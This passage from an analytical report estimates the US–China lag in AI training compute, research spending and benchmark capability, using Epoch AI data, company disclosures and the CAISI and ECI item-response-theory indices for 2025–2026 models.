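If both trends had continued, the backward-looking lag would have grown since then. In January 2027 the Chinese trend would reach the level the other trend reached in January 2025, so the backward-looking lag would be two years, and the ratio would have grown to 23. These are projections from data that end in January 2025, and they can be only partly tested against the database.

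### Dating the lag by threshold

An analyst can measure the lag directly by picking a level of training compute, finding the first model from each country to reach it, and counting the months between them. This method doesn't require growth rates.

GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, is the obvious threshold for dating the lag. The table of models that Epoch AI published with its January 2026 capability comparison lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in September 2025. If that figure is right, one of China's largest models was still below GPT-4's scale 30 months later, so the lag based on these two entries is at least 30 months.

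But that table covers models with scores on the capabilities index, and other Chinese models used more compute. A separate list, which Epoch AI compiled by mid-2025, covers models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Four of its 33 models are Chinese:

- ByteDance's Doubao-pro, at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, at 3.6 × 10²⁵
- Zhipu's GLM-4, at 1.2 × 10²⁵
- Huawei's Pangu Ultra, at 1.1 × 10²⁵

The estimates for the first two, GLM-4-Plus and Doubao-pro, are above GPT-4's training compute. The GLM-4-Plus figure appears to be imputed and deserves little weight, but the Doubao-pro figure comes from the model's parameters and training data and is graded "high-precision" on the list. According to AI Proem's *ByteDance's AI Legacy and Strategy*, ByteDance first released the Doubao family in May 2024. Doubao-pro therefore passed GPT-4's level between May 2024 and mid-2025, a lag of 14 to 27 months.

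Other thresholds give other lags:

| Threshold (FLOP) | First US model on record | First Chinese model on record | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | GPT-4, March 2023 | GLM-4, January 2024 | 10 months |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4, March 2023 | Doubao-pro, between May 2024 and mid-2025 | 14 to 27 months |
| 10²⁶ | Grok 3, February 2025 | none by August 2026 | at least 18 months |

The lag is longer at higher thresholds, as expected if US compute has grown faster. But the 10-month figure understates China's lag, because GPT-4 went well past 10²⁵ and GLM-4 only just passed it. The last row shows only that no Chinese run above 10²⁶ is on record, since many Chinese models have no compute figure.

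The errors in the estimates are also much larger than the differences between the models. The estimate for Qwen3-Max is graded only "speculative". The table grades the GPT-4 estimate "likely", although Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate. Each grade's margin of error is a 90 per cent interval.

If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the widths implied by the grades in the table, the chance that Qwen3-Max actually used less compute than GPT-4 is only about 55 per cent. If "high-precision" allows the same margin as "confident", the chance that Doubao-pro used more than GPT-4 is about 54 per cent. These entries can't show when a Chinese developer first passed GPT-4, and any threshold date that depends on one or two of them could easily be wrong.

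The trend comparison is less sensitive to this kind of error. With 49 models in one group and 60 in the other, an estimate that is too high tends to offset one that is too low. Errors that all point the same way, such as imputed values consistently too high or large models missing from one country's list, do not cancel out.

Chinese models are more likely to be missing from the data. The January 2025 study acknowledges that models are harder to find through Chinese-language documents and websites, though Epoch AI considers the problem limited at the frontier. The method used for the mid-2025 list also favours models from some developers. Epoch AI reviewed every recent release from developers with enough hardware for very large training runs, but ByteDance was the only Chinese company among the seven it named.

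To find other Chinese models, the staff looked for high scores on two Chinese leaderboards. That search could easily miss a model that was trained with a great deal of compute but performed poorly. Wu and colleagues point out that companies outside the AI industry train large models from scratch more often in China, and mention a 560-billion-parameter model from Meituan, which is best known for food delivery. Any large Chinese training run that the search missed would make the real lag shorter than the measured one.

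The estimates also change between editions. From the mid-2025 list to the January 2026 table, the estimate for Grok 3 fell from 4.6 × 10²⁶ to 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 3.6 × 10²⁵ to 2.7 × 10²⁵. The list had a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4, but Epoch AI marks its compute as unknown in the later table. Combining figures from two editions can therefore add or remove several months of apparent lag.

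### The record for 2026

DeepSeek again published the inputs to the formula for its next large model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, trained on 33 trillion tokens. Six times the product of active parameters and tokens is 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure as in the table that Epoch AI published in August 2026. The model came out in April 2026, 16 months after DeepSeek-V3, and took 2.9 times as much compute to train. Compute therefore grew about 2.2x a year, slower than the Chinese trend up to January 2025, but this rate is for only one company.

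The same table lists 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026. It lists no training compute for GLM-5, GLM-5.1 or GLM-5.2, for Alibaba's models from Qwen 3.5 to Qwen 3.7, or for Kimi K2.6. Some of these rows are still graded "confident", but that grade doesn't refer to compute. Epoch AI uses one grade for compute, parameters and training data size together, and it covers only the values that are present.

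Commentators quote Kimi K3's total parameter count, 2.8 trillion, but the formula for training compute uses only the parameters activated for each token. The ratio of total to active parameters varies between models (it is 18 in DeepSeek-V3 and 33 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro), so the total is not a reliable guide to compute.

The record is even less complete for US models. The tables contain no training compute for the leading closed US models of 2026, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also estimated that frontier training compute had grown roughly 5x a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval from 4x to 6x. If that growth had continued from Grok 4, the largest training run would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by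 July 2026. The database can't show whether nobody trained a model that large or a company did and kept its size secret.

The choice of US model therefore decides the lag for 2026. Here are three backward-looking lags for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all of them from Epoch AI's figures:

| Comparison | Ratio of US to Chinese compute | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵, speculative), converted at 4.8x a year | 6.8 | 15 months |
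| Grok 4 (5.0 × 10²⁶, speculative), converted at 4.8x a year | 52 | 30 months |
| GPT-4's release date, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro is still below GPT-4 | 2.2 | more than 37 months |

The first two lags assume that US compute grew smoothly, but it did not. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4 and used only about three times GPT-4's compute, while Grok 4 used 24 times as much as GPT-4. The last lag uses real dates, but it describes DeepSeek rather than China, because ByteDance may have passed GPT-4's compute level by mid-2025. None of the three measures the national lag in 2026. The best available evidence for that is still the pair of trends from January 2025, which nobody can extend properly while the largest training runs in both countries are missing from the record.

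A very large Chinese training run may be under way. On 7 August 2026, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that ByteDance was training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters, but could not verify it. According to The Next Web's *ByteDance is training a 10-trillion-parameter model to chase the frontier*, the project was in early pre-training, a stage that can take three to six months.

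If the model had DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share of active parameters and was trained on the same 33 trillion tokens, pre-training would take about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With DeepSeek-V3's larger share, it would take about 1.1 × 10²⁶. ByteDance would have used three to five times GPT-4's compute. At the upper estimate, it would be the first Chinese developer on record to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 18 months after xAI did.

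## Final runs, experiments and post-training as different compute gaps

If ByteDance finishes that model, the gap between the two countries' largest known training runs will shrink, but Chinese developers may still have far less compute for everything else. People use "the compute gap" for at least four quantities:

- the compute in each country's largest final training run
- the compute that went into each country's best model, which is often not the largest
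- all research compute, including experiments and failed runs as well as final runs
- all the compute a developer has, including the chips that run finished models for users

Epoch AI's two-year estimate and the threshold dates both describe final runs, because model databases record little else.

### How much research compute goes into final runs

MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their listing documents disclosed how much they had spent on research compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used these documents to estimate how much of that money went into the models the companies released, and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

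For each Chinese company they took a year of disclosed spending and the models it released in a year starting one quarter later, since a company pays for training some months before a release. They then converted each model's training compute into dollars:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assumed that the companies used Nvidia H800 chips, ran them at 15 to 35 per cent of peak speed in pre-training and paid $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. To get a range for the total, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values for the uncertain inputs.

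These assumptions roughly fit DeepSeek-V3. With 25 per cent utilisation and the 8-bit peak speed, the formula gives 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.79 million DeepSeek reported.

The OpenAI estimate is less direct. Epoch AI started from press reports that OpenAI would spend $3 billion on training compute in 2024, plus $1 billion on research compute as one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion for research and $5 billion in total. The reports relied on documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so spending for the last quarter was a projection. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive of the final runs, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. The estimated cost of that run ranges from about $130 million, with the lowest value for every input, to $1.2 billion with the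 highest, which is almost a quarter of the $5 billion total.

The last two columns here follow from Denain and Wu's totals and percentages:

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share on final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
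| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

Final runs accounted for less than half of research compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs but 35 times as much on research compute overall. For Z.ai, the ratios are 18 and 23. Comparing only final runs therefore understates OpenAI's advantage in research compute. Z.ai's entire research budget was also less than half of what OpenAI spent on final runs, so Z.ai could not have matched those runs even if it had run no experiments.

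The true ratios could be higher or lower. OpenAI's figure covers an earlier period than the others, and its research spending was still rising. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for 2025. Z.ai disclosed only what it paid outside providers for compute, not what it spent on its own hardware, so its real total is higher and the share it spent on final runs is probably lower. Both Chinese companies are small. Alibaba and ByteDance probably spend much more on research, and if so, the gap between the two countries' leading companies is narrower than the table shows.

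These figures are also amounts of money, which do not convert directly into FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail or researchers are still deciding what to run next, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on a final run.

### Whether followers need fewer experiments

A company at the frontier has to test many ideas that turn out not to work. Companies behind it can avoid some of those tests by reading its papers, studying how its models behave or training on their outputs. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. If followers therefore need less compute for experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their research compute.

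MiniMax fits this hypothesis, since its share is more than twice OpenAI's. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai is a follower too, and its share is close to OpenAI's.

MiniMax's result depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent, almost the same as Z.ai's. Denain and Wu treat this as a lower bound because they could subtract Hailuo's final runs but not the experiments behind them. A share for language models alone would be most useful here, since the capability lag comes from tests of language models, but the disclosures don't list language models separately.

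Even a clear difference between companies in the share of spending that goes to final runs would be hard to interpret. A company with little money may run few experiments because it can't afford more, which would raise its share even if it copied nothing. A company that copies well might use the savings to test more of its own ideas, and its share would then look like OpenAI's. Epoch AI draws a narrower conclusion from the same data, that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, whatever they learn from others.

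### Comparing whole companies

Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. Anthropic's total covers all its compute, including the chips that serve its customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts this total at $6.8 billion, based on press reports, compared with $16.3 billion for OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai together disclosed $357 million in research compute. Anthropic put most of its 2025 compute spending into research and training, so it spent at least nine or ten times as much on research and training as the two companies combined.

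*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023. If half of that went to research, its research spending roughly matched what Z.ai spent in the year to June 2025, so Z.ai was about 18 months behind. Anthropic's spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

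Lin Junyang made his estimate of a ten- to hundredfold gap at a conference in Beijing in January 2026, less than two months before he announced his resignation from the Qwen team, according to EqualOcean's *Computing power is productivity* (2026). ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates his remarks. His estimate was an impression rather than a count, and he did not say which companies he was comparing, though he knew Alibaba's own resources well.

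Lin added that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into next-generation research, while his team used the vast majority of its compute to meet delivery commitments. If so, the gap in research compute is wider than the gap in total compute. Suppose a US company has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one and uses half of them for research, while the Chinese company uses a fifth. The US company then has 25 times as much research compute.

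Revenue from serving users can also pay for research. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt of chips that cost $10 to $15 million. He says a company can spend the difference on training. A Chinese company that earns less from each chip can't expand its research as quickly, even if it uses the same share of its chips to serve users.

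Estimates of chip numbers also suggest that US developers have more computing capacity than China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI were together using the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million for the whole of China, including chips for surveillance and recommendation algorithms. A colleague of its author reached 2.7 million by counting chip supplies instead of uses.

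The agreement between those two figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2.8 million assumes that a fifth of China's chips are working at any moment. The author considers 10 to 30 per cent plausible, which would give a total of between 5.6 million and 1.9 million. In the same analysis, the author estimates that all Chinese model training and research needs about 128,000 chips, but admits that this involves a good deal of guesswork. OpenAI used roughly half of its 1.7 million chips for research and development in 2025, nearly seven times the Chinese estimate.

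### Why the largest run is a poor guide to the best model

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored 147 on the ECI and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch grades both compute estimates as speculative. If their errors are independent and as large as that grade allows, there is about a one-in-four chance that Grok 4 used less compute than GPT-5.

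Epoch AI considers Grok 4, like Grok 3, probably inefficient for its size, and an Epoch author guesses the same about Doubao-pro, one of the largest Chinese runs on record. A comparison of each country's largest runs may therefore pair two inefficient models, neither of which was its country's best.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI was getting its gains from post-training and, under pressure from competitors, probably did not want to spend the time needed to scale post-training further. OpenAI's total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. Measuring the US frontier by OpenAI's final runs would therefore show a fall in 2025, even though the company's research compute probably rose.

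### The shift to post-training

Kourabi and Patel (2026) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone produced 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models. A database that recorded only pre-training would show no growth in compute across those models.

Qian cites compute shares from SemiAnalysis, the firm where Kourabi and Patel work, in which post-training overtakes pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic between early 2024 and late 2026. The later shares are projections. The remaining compute rises from 28 per cent of the total to 38 per cent over the period, and Qian does not explain what it is for. SemiAnalysis wrote in June 2025 that laboratories were still spending little on reinforcement learning compared with pre-training. If both accounts are right, most of the shift came after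 that.

Kourabi and Patel also estimate that in January 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team was using about 5 per cent as much compute for post-training as for pre-training. Qian gives each stage's share of total compute, which can be converted to the same ratio. In early 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic used 5 ÷ 67, or about 7 per cent, as much compute for post-training as for pre-training. The projection for late 2026 is 55 ÷ 7, or nearly eight times as much. On these estimates, Qwen's ratio in January 2026 was lower than OpenAI's and Anthropic's two years earlier.

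Post-training spending is not a reliable measure of how far China is behind. Kourabi and Patel believe that Google had spent under 5 per cent as much on post-training as on pre-training when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. That ratio is similar to Qwen's, yet Google was at the frontier.

Post-training compute is also harder to count. In reinforcement learning, some chips generate the model's attempts at a problem while others use the scored attempts to adjust its parameters. Generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it, and the two groups of chips often have to wait for each other. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) measured this on open models in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*. In one run, with a Qwen3 model on 256 chips, three-quarters of the chips only generated attempts, and the system discarded 60 per cent of the attempts it started. The training chips waited 30 per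 cent of the time and reached only 10.5 per cent of their peak speed. In another run, with Z.ai's GLM-5, the training chips waited 74 per cent of the time.

An hour of reinforcement learning on a given chip therefore tends to produce far fewer FLOP than an hour of pre-training. Researchers have little evidence for converting one into the other. Denain and Wu put utilisation during reinforcement learning at 5 to 20 per cent in the body of their article, but at 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. As US companies move chips from pre-training to post-training, a lag measured in FLOP could shrink even if the gap in chips stays the same.

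### Which gap to compare with the capability lag

Each definition gives a different backward-looking lag. The conversions for final runs use growth of 4.8x a year, as before. Those for research spending and total compute use 4x, roughly the rate at which Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing capacity grew in 2024 and 2025:

| Definition of the gap | Comparison | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest final run | Grok 4 and Doubao-pro | 20 | 23 months |
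| Final run of a leading model | GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B Thinking | 14 | 20 months |
| Trend of the largest final runs, January 2025 | Other countries and China | 8.4 | 16 months |
| Research spending | OpenAI and Z.ai | 23 | 27 months |
| Research spending | OpenAI and MiniMax | 35 | 31 months |
| All compute | Lin's range | 10 to 100 | 20 to 40 months |

The lags for research spending and total compute are the least certain. Both depend on the assumption that 4x growth also held before 2024, and the research figures leave out the six to nine months between OpenAI's spending period and those of the Chinese companies.

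The compute used for the best model's final run, including post-training, is the right quantity to compare with a capability lag, because the score and the compute then describe the same model. If the capability lag is shorter than the compute lag, the Chinese developer got more performance from each FLOP than the US developer did at the same level of compute. Compute estimates for individual pairs of models are too uncertain for this comparison, since the GPT-5 estimate alone could be wrong by a factor of 30. The 16-month trend is a better estimate because it averages over many models, although it selects them by size. Using it, the difference between the compute and capability lags remains the nine months already calculated.

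Using the largest run instead would increase the difference to about 16 months. Much of that increase would come from Grok 4's low efficiency, which is irrelevant to how Chinese developers keep up with GPT-5.

The gap is largest when measured by research compute, at 20 months or more. Part of this is expected, because OpenAI runs experiments to find which methods work, and competitors can use some of the results without repeating the experiments. They should therefore need less research compute to reach the same score. Research compute matters more for which country finds the next major method, and for whether Chinese developers could keep improving at the same pace if US companies stopped releasing models to learn from.

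Total compute is the least useful comparison, because a company with more users needs more chips whether or not its models are better. Serving users affects the capability lag only indirectly, by taking chips away from research and bringing in revenue to buy more.

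## The capability lag on combined indices

No single benchmark can measure the capability lag over the whole period since GPT-4, because a test that could distinguish between models in 2023 is usually too easy to do so in 2026. Testers also run different models on different benchmarks, so the models' average scores aren't directly comparable. Combined indices are meant to solve both problems.

Two organisations use such an index to measure the time gap between China and the United States: Epoch AI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that evaluates AI models. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, combines 41 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Overview*). CAISI (2026) combined 16 benchmarks across 35 models in its evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

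### Item response theory

Both indices use item response theory, which researchers first developed for human exams. Each AI model has an ability, written θ (theta), and each question has a difficulty, written δ (delta). The probability that the model answers the question correctly depends only on the difference between them:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. If ability is two units higher, it succeeds 88 per cent of the time, and if it is two units lower, 12 per cent.

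A computer estimates the abilities θ and difficulties δ together by finding the values that best fit a table of which models solved which questions. A model that solves questions most others fail gets a high ability, and a question that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty. Two models don't need to have taken the same tests, as long as other models took both tests, because those models' scores show which test was harder.

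Only differences between the values matter, so adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would change no probability. The zero point is therefore a matter of choice, and so are the units. CAISI chose units in which a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has odds of 9.

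In May 2026 CAISI gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro a score of 800 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1260. The gap is 460 points:

ratio of odds = 10^(460 / 400) = 14.1

The formula makes this ratio the same for every question, because the question's difficulty cancels out when two models attempt it. The difference in success rates still varies a great deal:

| DeepSeek-V4-Pro's chance on a question | GPT-5.5's expected chance |
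|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The odds ratio of 14 is larger than the ratio on most individual benchmarks, partly because a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 32 per cent, an odds ratio of about five. The ratio was smaller on CAISI's other benchmarks, apart from a maths test on which GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent. Suppose DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a 10 per cent chance on half of a benchmark's questions and a 90 per cent chance on the rest, so that it scores 50 per cent. If GPT-5.5's odds were 14 times higher on every question, it would score about 80 per cent, and its odds on the whole benchmark would be only four times higher.

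### How the ECI differs

The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

expected score = σ(α × [C − D])

C is the model's capability (its ECI score), and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The extra term α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how fast scores rise with capability. CAISI left the slope out of its formula because the simpler version was easy to use and predicted results well.

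Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

An ECI gap therefore has no single translation into odds. Eight points multiply the odds by 1.9 on WeirdML and by 5.4 on ARC-AGI.

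The slope also affects how much each benchmark counts. A steep benchmark strongly influences the scores of models whose capability is close to its difficulty, because it separates them sharply. It hardly distinguishes models far above or below that level, which all score near 100 per cent or near zero. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes this as giving more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal. CAISI sets the weights itself, giving equal weight to each subject area and to each benchmark within an area.

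The ECI needs only one score per benchmark, so Epoch AI can combine its own test results with scores from independent leaderboards and developers' reports. That lets it cover well over a hundred models going back to early 2023. CAISI needs the result on every question and runs the tests itself, so it covers fewer models under more uniform conditions.

Epoch AI fixes the ECI's scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores therefore have no margin of error, and every other model's margin of error is relative to them.

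### Seven months on average

Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had lagged US models by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. GPT-4 had led the index for an unusually long time, about a year. By Epoch AI's count, the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. The seven-month average includes the long early lag, which has not recurred.

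Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026 allow a more recent average under the same rule, which counts the time since the leading US model was no more than one point better. This table applies the rule to each model that held the Chinese lead in 2026:

| Best Chinese model | Released | ECI | First US model more than one point better | Lag at release | Longest lag before the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
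| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | o3-pro, 10 June 2025 | 5.7 months | 7.6 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 5.7 months | 7.7 months |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March 2026 | 149.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 4.4 months | 4.6 months |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 4.6 months | 5.0 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months | 5.9 months |
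| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 5.2 months | 7.1 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months | 5.9 months by 1 September |

The daily lag averaged 6.0 months from 1 January to 1 September 2026. That is a month shorter than the older average, but this alone doesn't show that China was catching up, because the older average includes the GPT-4 period.

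Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max came closest to K3 among the Chinese models released in August, with a score of 156.4. A version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro dated 13 August scored 155.2, six points above the April version. The US frontier had also advanced, so by the same rule DeepSeek's lag at release fell only from 6.5 months to 6.2.

The September data have no score for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2. Commentators quote a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a figure from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. That figure is based on the cyber index, which includes benchmarks that are not in the general ECI (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*), so it is not a new estimate of the general lag.

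### Why eight points became four months

Epoch AI reported a shorter lag for open-weight models. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months and eight ECI points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11 points. But eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so a four-month lag seems far too short.

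Most of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch AI decided that an open model had caught up. It drew random samples from the benchmark scores and recalculated the index for each sample. If the open model beat an older closed model in at least 5 per cent of the samples, it counted as having caught up, so a closed model that was ahead in 94 per cent of the samples would still count as matched. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's own score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

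Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows how much this can matter. In the data for that study it scored 151.6, almost eight points below GPT-5.5 Pro. The first leading US model to score higher than K2.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with 153.5. Under the stricter rule, K2.6 was therefore 6.3 months behind on 28 May. If K2.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro in at least 5 per cent of the samples, but beat GPT-5.3 Codex in fewer than 5 per cent, the lag would be counted from 5 February 2026 and would be 3.7 months, even though no scores had changed.

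Here are the four ways to convert the gap:

| Conversion of the eight-point gap | Months |
|---|---|
| Time between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 | 8.5 |
| Eight points at the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year | 6.9 |
| Epoch AI's average, if the open model must score higher | 6 |
| Epoch AI's average, if the closed model must not be significantly better | 4 |

The two longest figures differ because the US frontier advances in steps. In the September data, it rose only 0.3 points between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and mid-November, then almost three points in one day with Gemini 3 Pro. A later open model that scores just above GPT-5 therefore gets a match date in November, three months after GPT-5's release. The eight and a half months between the OpenAI models include that period of slow growth.

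The 5 per cent rule has a serious weakness for dating a lag, because it counts the open model as a match whenever there is no clear evidence that the closed model is better. Noisier scores therefore make the open model look more up to date, and the measured lag would tend to shrink if Epoch AI ran fewer tests. The four-month figure is better read as the shortest lag that the data don't rule out, and the six-month figure as the central estimate.

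The same difference in rules probably explains some of the disagreement between Epoch AI's older averages. Epoch estimated that open-weight models lagged by three months on average from January 2023 to October 2025, and Chinese models by seven months over nearly the same period, though it also says the two gaps closely resemble each other. Some of the remaining difference comes from Meta's open Llama models, which scored above the Chinese ones for part of 2023 and 2024.

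Both average lags for open-weight models may also be too short. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and that leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

### CAISI's estimates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2

In May 2026, CAISI concluded that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier. It found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. It also fitted a straight line to each country's best models over time and found that the US line tended to be about eight months ahead.

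The ECI also places the April version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro close to GPT-5, at 149.2 against 150.0. Counting from GPT-5's release gives a lag of 8.5 months on both indices. Epoch AI treats scores within one point as equal, so it counts from the release of GPT-5 Pro two months later and gets a lag of 6.5 months. For this model, the two organisations' methods differ almost entirely in how they date the lag.

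The indices agree less well on the distances between models. These are four models from CAISI's May evaluation, with the ECI scores that Epoch AI listed in September:

| Model | Released | CAISI score (95% interval) | ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 1260 (1232 to 1288) | 158.7 (156.4 to 161.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 999 (972 to 1026) | 155.0 (153.3 to 156.6) |
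| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 April 2026 | 800 (772 to 828) | 149.2 (147.5 to 151.2) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 March 2026 | 749 (703 to 795) | 149.3 (147.8 to 151.0) |

Both indices place DeepSeek-V4-Pro near GPT-5.4 mini, a small US model, and well below Claude Opus 4.6. But Claude Opus 4.6 is less than halfway from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale and about three-fifths of the way on the ECI, so lags in points on the two indices aren't directly comparable.

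In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, as similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025. That is a lag of 6.1 months at release. The ECI gives a lag of 6.9 months by Epoch AI's rule, because GLM-5.2's score of 152.0 was just over one point below Gemini 3 Pro's. If GLM-5.2 had scored 0.05 points higher, the rule would also have given 6.1 months.

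GLM-5.2 had a shorter lag on an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, the comparable Western model on that index came out in February, about four months before GLM-5.2.

CAISI's two results suggest rapid Chinese progress. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched a US model from August 2025, and GLM-5.2, released less than two months later, matched one from December. But part of this apparent four-month gain may come from a change in the tests. The May evaluation covered five subject areas, including abstract reasoning, which CAISI measured with the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 46 per cent on them, against GPT-5.5's 79. The overall scores in the July assessment come from 15 benchmarks, nine current and six older, which do not include ARC-AGI-2. The July assessment also adds ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on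 software, but has no DeepSeek-V4-Pro score for it.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored within about two percentage points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks that have scores for both Chinese models. GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead only on the eighth, CTF-Archive-Diamond. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 leads by only 2.8 points, or about two and a half months of progress at the US frontier's pace. CAISI also names the most similar US model in each case instead of interpolating between models, so some of the four months could be due to rounding.

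### What the intervals cover

CAISI's 95 per cent interval for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is plus or minus 28 points, or about half a month of progress at the US frontier. This assumes that GPT-5 was at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's level, in which case the frontier rose by about 460 points on CAISI's scale in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On the ECI, the 90 per cent interval for the same model gives a lag of 5.2 to 8.5 months by Epoch AI's rule, with the US scores held fixed.

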